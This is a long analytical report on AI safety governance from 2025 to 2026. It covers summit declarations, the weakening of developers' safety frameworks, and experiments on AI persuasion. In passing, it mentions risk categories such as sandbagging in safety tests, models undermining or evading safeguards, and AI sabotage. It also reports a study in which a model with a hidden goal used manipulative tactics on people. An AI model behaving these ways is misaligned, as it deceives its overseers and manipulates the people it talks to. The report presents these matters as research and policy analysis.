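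Governments were divided much as they had been in Paris. At the UN Security Council, the US rejected international controls while China called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). At the General Assembly, President Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK as an "honest broker" for one set of global principles (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's calls for coordination but thought the situation required practical solutions (in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

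### The Paris Call

Macron then hosted a second Paris declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. Governments offered confidential channels for whistleblowers. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has no passage on misinformation, bias, jobs or energy use. In 21 months, the focus of Macron's declarations had moved from those issues to security and loss of control.

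The declaration's promises are looser than they sound. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" only with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, so the commitment adds nothing in countries without such standards. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

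The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the first day. The Dutch list, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omitted the company Sakana AI. The omission may be a clerical error, but nothing in the declaration would stop a signatory from leaving.

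### The UN appeal and the Manchester Compact

UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The meeting was closer to the 2025 Paris summit than its name suggests. Its formal outcome was a call for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity, and participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

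The next day Guterres gave the Security Council a broader list of dangers than the Paris Call contains. He listed AI on the battlefield first and AI-driven falsehoods second. "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace," he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Two weeks earlier, another group of governments had left misinformation off its agenda.

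Burnham's proposal followed a letter that the AI Security Institute sent on 29 November. He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

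Burnham responded by proposing a "Manchester Compact" for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. His *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its communiqués. Because the US is a member, Burnham will need either Trump's agreement or a text so mild that it requires little agreement from him.

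| Text | Main concerns | Support by early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Access, market power, jobs, energy, information integrity | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Non-binding |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Models that evade safeguards or enter real systems | Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, and the Commission president | An appeal to companies and governments |
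| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | At least nine governments and nine companies | Voluntary promises without deadlines |
| Guterres's appeal, November 2026 | AI risks generally, with independent oversight | No agreed text | A request to member states |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Human control, disclosure, outside checks, misuse | No agreed text | A British aim for the 2027 G20 |

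### How much an agenda reveals

National competitiveness and the wish to involve more countries are more convincing explanations for the 2025 agenda than new evidence about AI risks or American politics. The main new assessment of those risks, published less than two weeks before the summit, gave leaders no reason to think severe risks had shrunk. American politics explains the US refusal to sign the summit declaration but not the French program, because France had chosen its themes in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

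New evidence better explains the change in 2026. The September signatories cited specific kinds of incident, and Burnham cited his own institute's letter. But governments with access to the same news responded differently, and the country with the most advanced companies did not join. The Paris Call omitted bias and misinformation because its organizers had called a meeting about a different subject, not because new evidence had shown that those problems had gone away.

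A risk's absence from a summit agenda is weak evidence that governments have stopped recognizing it, because each host chooses its own themes. After Paris, the UK institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and Bengio's group produced a second report. Several developers published safety frameworks around the time of the summit because the commitments they had made in Seoul were due then, regardless of the agenda.

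A presence on the agenda is not strong evidence of commitment either, particularly when many governments sign. About 60 countries accepted the general language of February 2025, while nine had joined the more specific Paris Call by the day after its launch. The Paris Call was new and still open, so the comparison is a little unfair, but endorsing "trustworthy" AI is easier than promising to publish test results. Spending is better evidence. Alongside the proposed compact, the UK government announced another £500 million, which it can spend without the G20's consent, for a package that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

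## The case that competition between developers drives removals

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. Many have since done so, usually making their promises weaker. One explanation is that companies are competing. A developer may still believe that a risk is real but reduce its duties, or drop the category, because its rivals do not bear the same burden.

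### How the pressure works

Testing for a listed category costs money, and a bad result can delay a model, as happened with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. A rival that does not list the risk can release its own model in the meantime.

Competition can create a collective action problem. Suppose two developers both think a risk deserves testing, and each would rather both test than neither. If one tests, the other gains a competitive advantage by skipping the tests. If one skips them, the other falls behind by continuing, and the public gains little because people can find the dangerous capability elsewhere. Each developer is therefore better off skipping the tests regardless of what the other does, so they reach an outcome that neither wanted.

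The argument rests on assumptions that may not hold. Customers, staff or investors may punish a careless company, and a law can require the same safeguard from every developer. A single developer's caution also matters a great deal when only its model has the dangerous ability. Competitive pressure should therefore be greatest when several companies have similar models and no law requires the safeguard.

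### Clauses about rivals' conduct

Several leading developers have written this reasoning into their frameworks. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a Tracked Category if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

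The last condition is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards, since nearly any safeguards would be more protective. The first condition constrains OpenAI more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has fewer conditions. When the company decides whether it has reduced a model's misuse risk enough for release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if the security matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when such a comparison has affected a decision. For models that speed up AI research, the listed release factors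 do not include rivals, but the security rules still do.

Such clauses had appeared before. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic provision under which the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". They also note that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if another company had a similar model.

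Some researchers worry that these provisions could weaken standards across the industry, because one developer's cuts lower the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum counters that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The careful developer's problem is real, but solving it with these provisions still lets the least careful developer influence what everyone else does.

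These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect safeguards. None of them lets a company drop a risk category because its rivals do not list it, so they are weaker evidence that competition drives removals.

### Anthropic's removal of unilateral pauses

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. If a model in training became comparable to one that needed stronger security, Anthropic had to pause until that security was in place. It had also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

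Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed these commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. The company argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever other developers do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

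It made some narrower promises about competitors, mostly concerning "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
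- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation the collective action argument addresses. It does limit its use of that argument. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. It must also explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors.

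Anthropic's easing of its safety restrictions is the clearest case of a developer naming competition as its reason. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The explanation is fairly credible because it is less flattering than a claim to have found better criteria, although it also lets the company shift some of the blame to others. However, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a rival forces it to choose between pausing and falling behind, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected.

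Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He added that readers had too easily come away with the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Those caveats are a reasonable defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but they also mean that the old commitment was weakest when people would most need it. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

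The revision mostly downgraded risk categories. Anthropic still lists biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but attaches looser consequences to them. Version 3.0 came closer to a removal by omitting Anthropic's earlier promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it could not yet define a threshold. That list was much like OpenAI's Research Categories. Zhu found no mention of the promise's removal in Anthropic's account of the revision.

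### Loosened thresholds at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI have made some of their rules less precise. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of both companies' frameworks, and Zhu later examined further revisions.

| Developer and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model can speed up AI progress, or has done so, substantially (for example, to twice the 2020–2024 rate) | A model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with "historical rates" |
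| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Two cyberattack thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One general cyberattack threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A weapons threshold that refers to particular laboratory protocols and self-replicating agents | A weapons threshold based on help in "reference scenarios" |
| xAI, August 2025 | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
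| xAI, June 2026 | A model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security |

In the first change, Google DeepMind loosened the rule by removing the figure and the word "can". Without "can", a model that is able to speed up research no longer crosses the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

Vague thresholds help a company under competitive pressure, because it can decide whether a model has exceeded them after seeing the results. But precise thresholds can also turn out to be wrong. xAI's old limit was lenient: it would have allowed a model that was dishonest 49% of the time. Google DeepMind published reasons for its revision, but xAI did not explain any of its four, so outsiders have little evidence of why it made them.

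### How Zhu measured revisions

*Silent Revision*, which Zhu published in September 2026, is the most systematic study of how these frameworks change. Zhu collected every public version from the twelve developers that had issued a framework after the Seoul summit. Seven of them had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by comparing the text before and after each one.

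Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the earlier version in the later one and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Commitments that appeared only in the later version counted as additions. A change was *material* if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

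Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post. A change was *announced* if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partly announced* if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Zhu classified all other changes as *silent*.

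If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

- Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- Lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57% on a strict count, which includes the partly announced ones, and 24% on a lenient count, which excludes them. Someone who relied on OpenAI's change log would therefore have properly understood fewer than half of the changes.

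OpenAI disclosed the removal of persuasion in the fourth of the log's twelve items, where it said it would handle persuasion outside the framework and explained how. In 2023, OpenAI had also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. In 2025 only an optional clause on outside evaluation remained, and OpenAI did not list that change in the log.

### What the study found

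The eight revisions that came with an account from the developer contained 392 material changes. Developers did not mention 30% of these changes at all, and the figure rises to 64% if partly announced changes are included. In a typical example of a partly announced change, Microsoft said it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, when it had moved from every six months to every twelve.

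The overall downward share of 75%, which covers commitments that developers weakened, removed or relocated, hides large differences between companies.

| Developer | Revisions | Downward share of changes to existing commitments | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 94% (30 of 32) | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 88% (103 of 117) | 62% | 24% |
| Naver | 1 | 73% (11 of 15) | 71% | 25% |
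| Microsoft | 1 | 69% (9 of 13) | 86% | 62% |
| xAI | 4 | 65% (43 of 66) | No account | No account |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59% (23 of 39) | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 46% (11 of 24) | 67% | 42% |

Downward changes outnumber strengthenings at six of the seven developers, as one would expect if competition were pushing them all in the same direction. The differences between companies fit this explanation less well. Naver, a South Korean company, and Microsoft are outside the group of five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities, so competition at the frontier should affect them less. Yet the share of changes that are downward is higher at both companies than at Google DeepMind and xAI. The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies may have promised more in their first versions than they later found convenient, whether or not they had close rivals.

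On the strict reading, developers were also silent about 70% of downward changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. In *structural secrecy*, the people who write a change log know only about the changes they intended, so they miss others by accident. Such omissions would have no reason to favor the company. In *decoupling*, an organization shows outsiders impressive rules but acts more loosely in practice, so unfavorable changes should be less visible. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling better.

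The evidence for that is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. On the lenient reading, developers did not mention 33% of downward changes and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they were vaguer about the downward changes they did mention.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human coder. Models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass and the later checks. Anthropic is one of the seven developers, which might raise suspicions of leniency, but the results are unfavorable to it.

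The coders agreed closely on what had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes when classifying changes as announced, partly announced or silent. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes are downward is therefore much firmer than any particular figure for how many were silent.

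Zhu makes no claim about motive. The study has no comparison group outside the AI industry, so it cannot show whether weakening rules is specific to companies competing with each other or normal for new voluntary standards.

Zhu's study also counts commitments, so dropping an entire risk category could appear as one or two rows among dozens. Only 30 of roughly 480 material changes concerned the scope of evaluation, meaning which capabilities or risks a developer tests for, compared with 86 that concerned internal governance. Frameworks contain different numbers of each kind of commitment, so this does not prove that lists of risks are stable. But most of the changes Zhu recorded were to other duties in the frameworks. The study supports the view that voluntary promises tend to weaken, but it offers little evidence about why an entry such as persuasion disappears.

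### Developers that added risks

Developers often add to their risk lists, so competition does not simply shorten them. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation. According to Stelling and colleagues, the same revision was the first to let competitors' models count in its release decisions. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added earlier warning levels for some risks and raised the security it recommends for models that reach its misuse thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that revision, describes both changes as tightening. This is consistent with Zhu's coding, in which only six of the 16 changes to existing commitments were downward and 11 commitments were new.

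OpenAI also added risks in the revision that removed persuasion. Its new Research Categories included sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programs. Meta made 57 new commitments in April 2026, but it also changed its response to a "high" risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

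Someone who favors the competition argument can reply that many additions require little of developers. OpenAI does not have to test for a Research Category before each release, and Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". The reply has some force, but if a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, the company must prepare a safety case (a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level) before general release. The competition argument also becomes hard to refute if it predicts short lists but can explain long ones by saying that the new entries require little.

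Competition can also improve developers' safety practices. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to copy its rivals' better practices, especially when doing so takes few resources and causes no delays.

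### Experience as an alternative explanation

Developers usually say they revised their frameworks because they had learned something. OpenAI wrote that a year of research and use had given it "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk". Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) cited lessons from earlier versions and said the company had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the most critical threats.

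The explanation that developers revise their lists because they have learned more is most convincing when they say exactly what they learned. In its 2024 policy revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between some full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had decided that the ability, at the level it had first described, did not require those safeguards and should prompt further evaluation instead. Anthropic thus gave a technical reason for the downgrade, which an outside expert could dispute.

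OpenAI also gave a specific reason for one change. It had previously rerun its capability tests after adding safeguards, but now called this approach flawed and promised to assess each safeguard more thoroughly.

Google DeepMind removed the figure of twice the earlier rate from its AI research threshold, so "sharpened" is a poor description of the change. Experience might show that the figure was wrong, but that would call for a better figure or an explanation of why none would work, and Flynn and colleagues gave neither.

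Experience and competition are also hard to separate, because developers learn from experience how hard their promises are to keep. OpenAI learned that it needed automated tests to keep up with its releases, but the pace of those releases results from competition.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the competition argument for persuasion. OpenAI alone bore the burden of the category, and its models were one level below the one that would have required it to hold back a release. But persuasion had never delayed a release, and OpenAI kept cybersecurity and biology, which were at least as likely to delay one. OpenAI explained the removal by its five criteria and did not mention rivals. Its rivals had not listed persuasion during the sixteen months when OpenAI did, so competition alone does not explain why OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Some further change, such as the faster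 pace of releases, would have to explain the timing.

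## Whether AI persuasion was a small risk when it was removed

OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion rested mainly on severity, so assessing it requires knowing how persuasive the models were and how much harm persuasion of that strength can do. By April 2025 OpenAI had rated its recent models Medium based on a few short tests. Researchers have since run much larger experiments on people and found AI much more persuasive than human experts in persuasion. They also found that most of the effect fades within months, and nobody has shown that AI persuasion causes harm on the scale OpenAI's framework requires.

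### What OpenAI had measured

OpenAI published its persuasion scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-4o system card*, from August 2024, contains the most direct measurements of people's opinions. Staff compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each shifted people's views on political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve cases. These results put GPT-4o's text just above the threshold between Low and Medium risk.

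OpenAI tested the model's voice separately on more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. Some listened to a recording of the model or a person, and others had a conversation with one. The AI recordings were 78% as effective as the human recordings at shifting hypothetical party preferences, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8% and that of the AI recordings was slightly negative. OpenAI rated the voice's persuasion risk Low.

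Later system cards used a different set of tests. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes four:

- *ChangeMyView* borrows posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model writes a reply, and human evaluators grade AI and human replies from 1 to 5. The score is the probability that a random AI reply beats a random human one.
- *Political writing* asks people to choose the more persuasive of two short social media messages, written by different models in support of the same side.
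- *MakeMePay* is a simulated con. The model tries to get money out of GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100.
- *MakeMeSay* is a word game. The model tries to make GPT-4o say a codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o working out what the word is.

OpenAI ran some or all of these tests again for OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, *deep research system card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025).

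| Model | Against human writing | Obtained a payment | Won the codeword game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 studies) | No more persuasive than professional articles overall | Not reported | Not reported | Medium for text, Low for voice |
| o1 | 80th–90th percentile | 27% | About 20% better than GPT-4o | Medium |
| o3-mini | 80th–90th percentile | 79% before safeguards | 73% before safeguards | Medium |
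| Deep research | 80th–90th percentile | 36% | 24% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Not reported | 57% | 72% | Medium |

OpenAI said o1 did not reach the High risk level because it wrote about as persuasively as people do but did not outperform top human writers. On ChangeMyView, the company counted only scores above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance."

The two games gave erratic results. Deep research scored lower than GPT-4o on the codeword game, yet it extracted 21% of the available money in the payment game, more than any other model. GPT-4.5 received payments more often but raised less in total, because it had found the tactic of asking for only two or three dollars. The scores partly reflect which tactic a model happened to find, and they are weak evidence of how well it would manipulate a person.

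### What the tests left out

The ChangeMyView evaluation measures how persuasive a reply seems to a third party, without checking whether it changed anyone's mind. A model's percentile rank against human replies also doesn't show how large the effect is, since a model could beat nearly every human reply in a forum where hardly any reply persuades anyone.

In the payment and codeword games, the target is another AI model, GPT-4o, and the money is imaginary. GPT-4o may be easier or harder to fool than a person, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison. The company warned that its results were probably lower bounds, because better prompting or further training could bring out more ability.

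All the later tests consist of a single message or a single conversation, a weakness OpenAI had already acknowledged. The GPT-4.5 report, published about seven weeks before the removal, contained less evidence about people than earlier reports because it dropped both tests with human judges and kept only the two games between models.

OpenAI also argued that anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would prefer a cheaper and faster model to deep research, which was slow, expensive and subject to tight usage limits. That is a good reason to worry less about deep research, but it doesn't apply to GPT-4o, which was already cheap and fast.

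No test in the set could have detected the "country-wide change agent" of the old High level. A Medium rating therefore meant that a model had done about as well as ordinary human writers on tasks those writers could do, and it did not measure how the model could affect an election.

### Experiments on people

Some independent evidence was already available. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Francesco Salvi and colleagues posted a first version of their debate experiment in March 2024 and published it in May 2025 as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic personal details about the participant. When the two were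 not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than human opponents about 64% of the time. Without the details, it had no statistically clear advantage. They measured opinions only immediately after the debate.

A much larger study was under way when OpenAI removed persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The effects below are in points on scales like this one, so a ten-point shift does not mean that 10% of people changed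 sides.

Compared with a control group, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and the 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. OpenAI's Reddit test scores a single written reply, so it probably missed much of the added effect of conversation.

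The researchers found that larger models were more persuasive, but in a direct comparison the March version of GPT-4o beat the August version by 3.5 points. They attribute that gap to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. They would expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add about 3.2 points. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. With this help, a small, freely available model that people can run at home, outside OpenAI's safeguards, became at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

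Personal details added less than half a point on average, which seems to contradict Salvi and colleagues. Both results may be right, since the two teams used different tasks and different kinds of personal information. Still, the larger study gives little support to the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring its arguments. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in the US, Canada and Poland talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The model moved opposing voters by up to about four points in the US and about ten in Canada and Poland. Americans had presumably made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris long before these conversations. Effects on policy questions, which people think about less, may therefore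 overstate how much AI can sway voters in a presidential race.

### Against expert persuaders

Those studies left open whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited world-class debaters, paid canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Many could earn a bonus of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

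| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it. None of the human persuaders was convincingly better than the AI average.

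The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and held it to similar lengths, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted the shift in opinion for both humans and AI. The AI's advantage may be smaller in settings where people won't read 300 words at a time. The researchers did not test speech or persuaders whom the audience already trusted.

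In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they surveyed 2,782 of the participants again to find out how long the effect lasted. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage had shrunk to 1.5 points.

Opinions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the last of the four experiments, the AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt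 and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 14,779 people, found that AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the conversations with the largest effects on attitudes also had the largest effects on behaviour. A developer that tests only whether its model changes opinions could miss the model's ability to persuade people to act.

### Honest argument and manipulation

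OpenAI's old category covered both honest and dishonest persuasion, but a model that changes someone's mind with good evidence has not obviously harmed them. The experiments suggest that much of AI's persuasive power works this way. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive than that basic instruction did.

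Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims in the study as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Only 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

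The false claims may be a by-product, since the models did not need them to persuade. When the team told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. In the 2026 contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied. Lying therefore brings a persuader little extra success but also carries little risk. Someone whose case is false can still use the method of producing many plausible claims very quickly.

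Google DeepMind studied dishonest persuasion directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influencing people by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, a second talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, and a third read cards with one-sided arguments.

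The model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two versions were about equally effective on policy questions, and both were generally more effective than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how often a model tries to manipulate separately from how often it succeeds.

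The results also varied widely by subject. AI had its largest effects in finance, where people divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one and could stake a real bonus on their choice. It had its smallest effects in health, where the version with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Indian participants often responded differently from British and American ones. This variation makes any single persuasion score, like those OpenAI used to publish, hard to interpret.

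These findings weaken the case for treating all persuasion as dangerous but give some support for a narrower category. A model that uses manipulative tactics in one in eleven replies, after being told not to deceive, is worth monitoring even if those tactics are no more effective than honest argument.

### Outside the paid study

Field evidence before the removal was fairly reassuring. In October 2024 OpenAI reported on more than 20 operations that had tried to misuse its models, including covert propaganda campaigns. OpenAI found no evidence that the models had helped any of them build a viral audience. The company has an obvious interest in this finding, and it sees only the operations it catches. But the finding fits what political scientists know about campaigns. In 2020 Alexander Coppock and colleagues pooled 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless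 of the message, sender or audience.

A sceptic can accept the experimental results and still expect AI persuasion to have little effect outside the experiments. Participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, typically for 9 to 14 minutes. Most people will not do that voluntarily with a stranger's chatbot, and those who would are probably already interested in politics and harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in their 2025 study, and noted that the conditions that make AI most persuasive may be the hardest to reproduce in ordinary life. In digital media, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a more persuasive chatbot will have little effect if few people talk to it.

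If a campaign persuaded a hypothetical 5% of voters to have one such conversation, and they responded like the participants in the 2026 study, average opinion across the electorate would immediately move by about 0.6 points on the 100-point scale. After several months, the shift would shrink to about 0.1 points. Rival campaigns would presumably be doing the same thing in the other direction.

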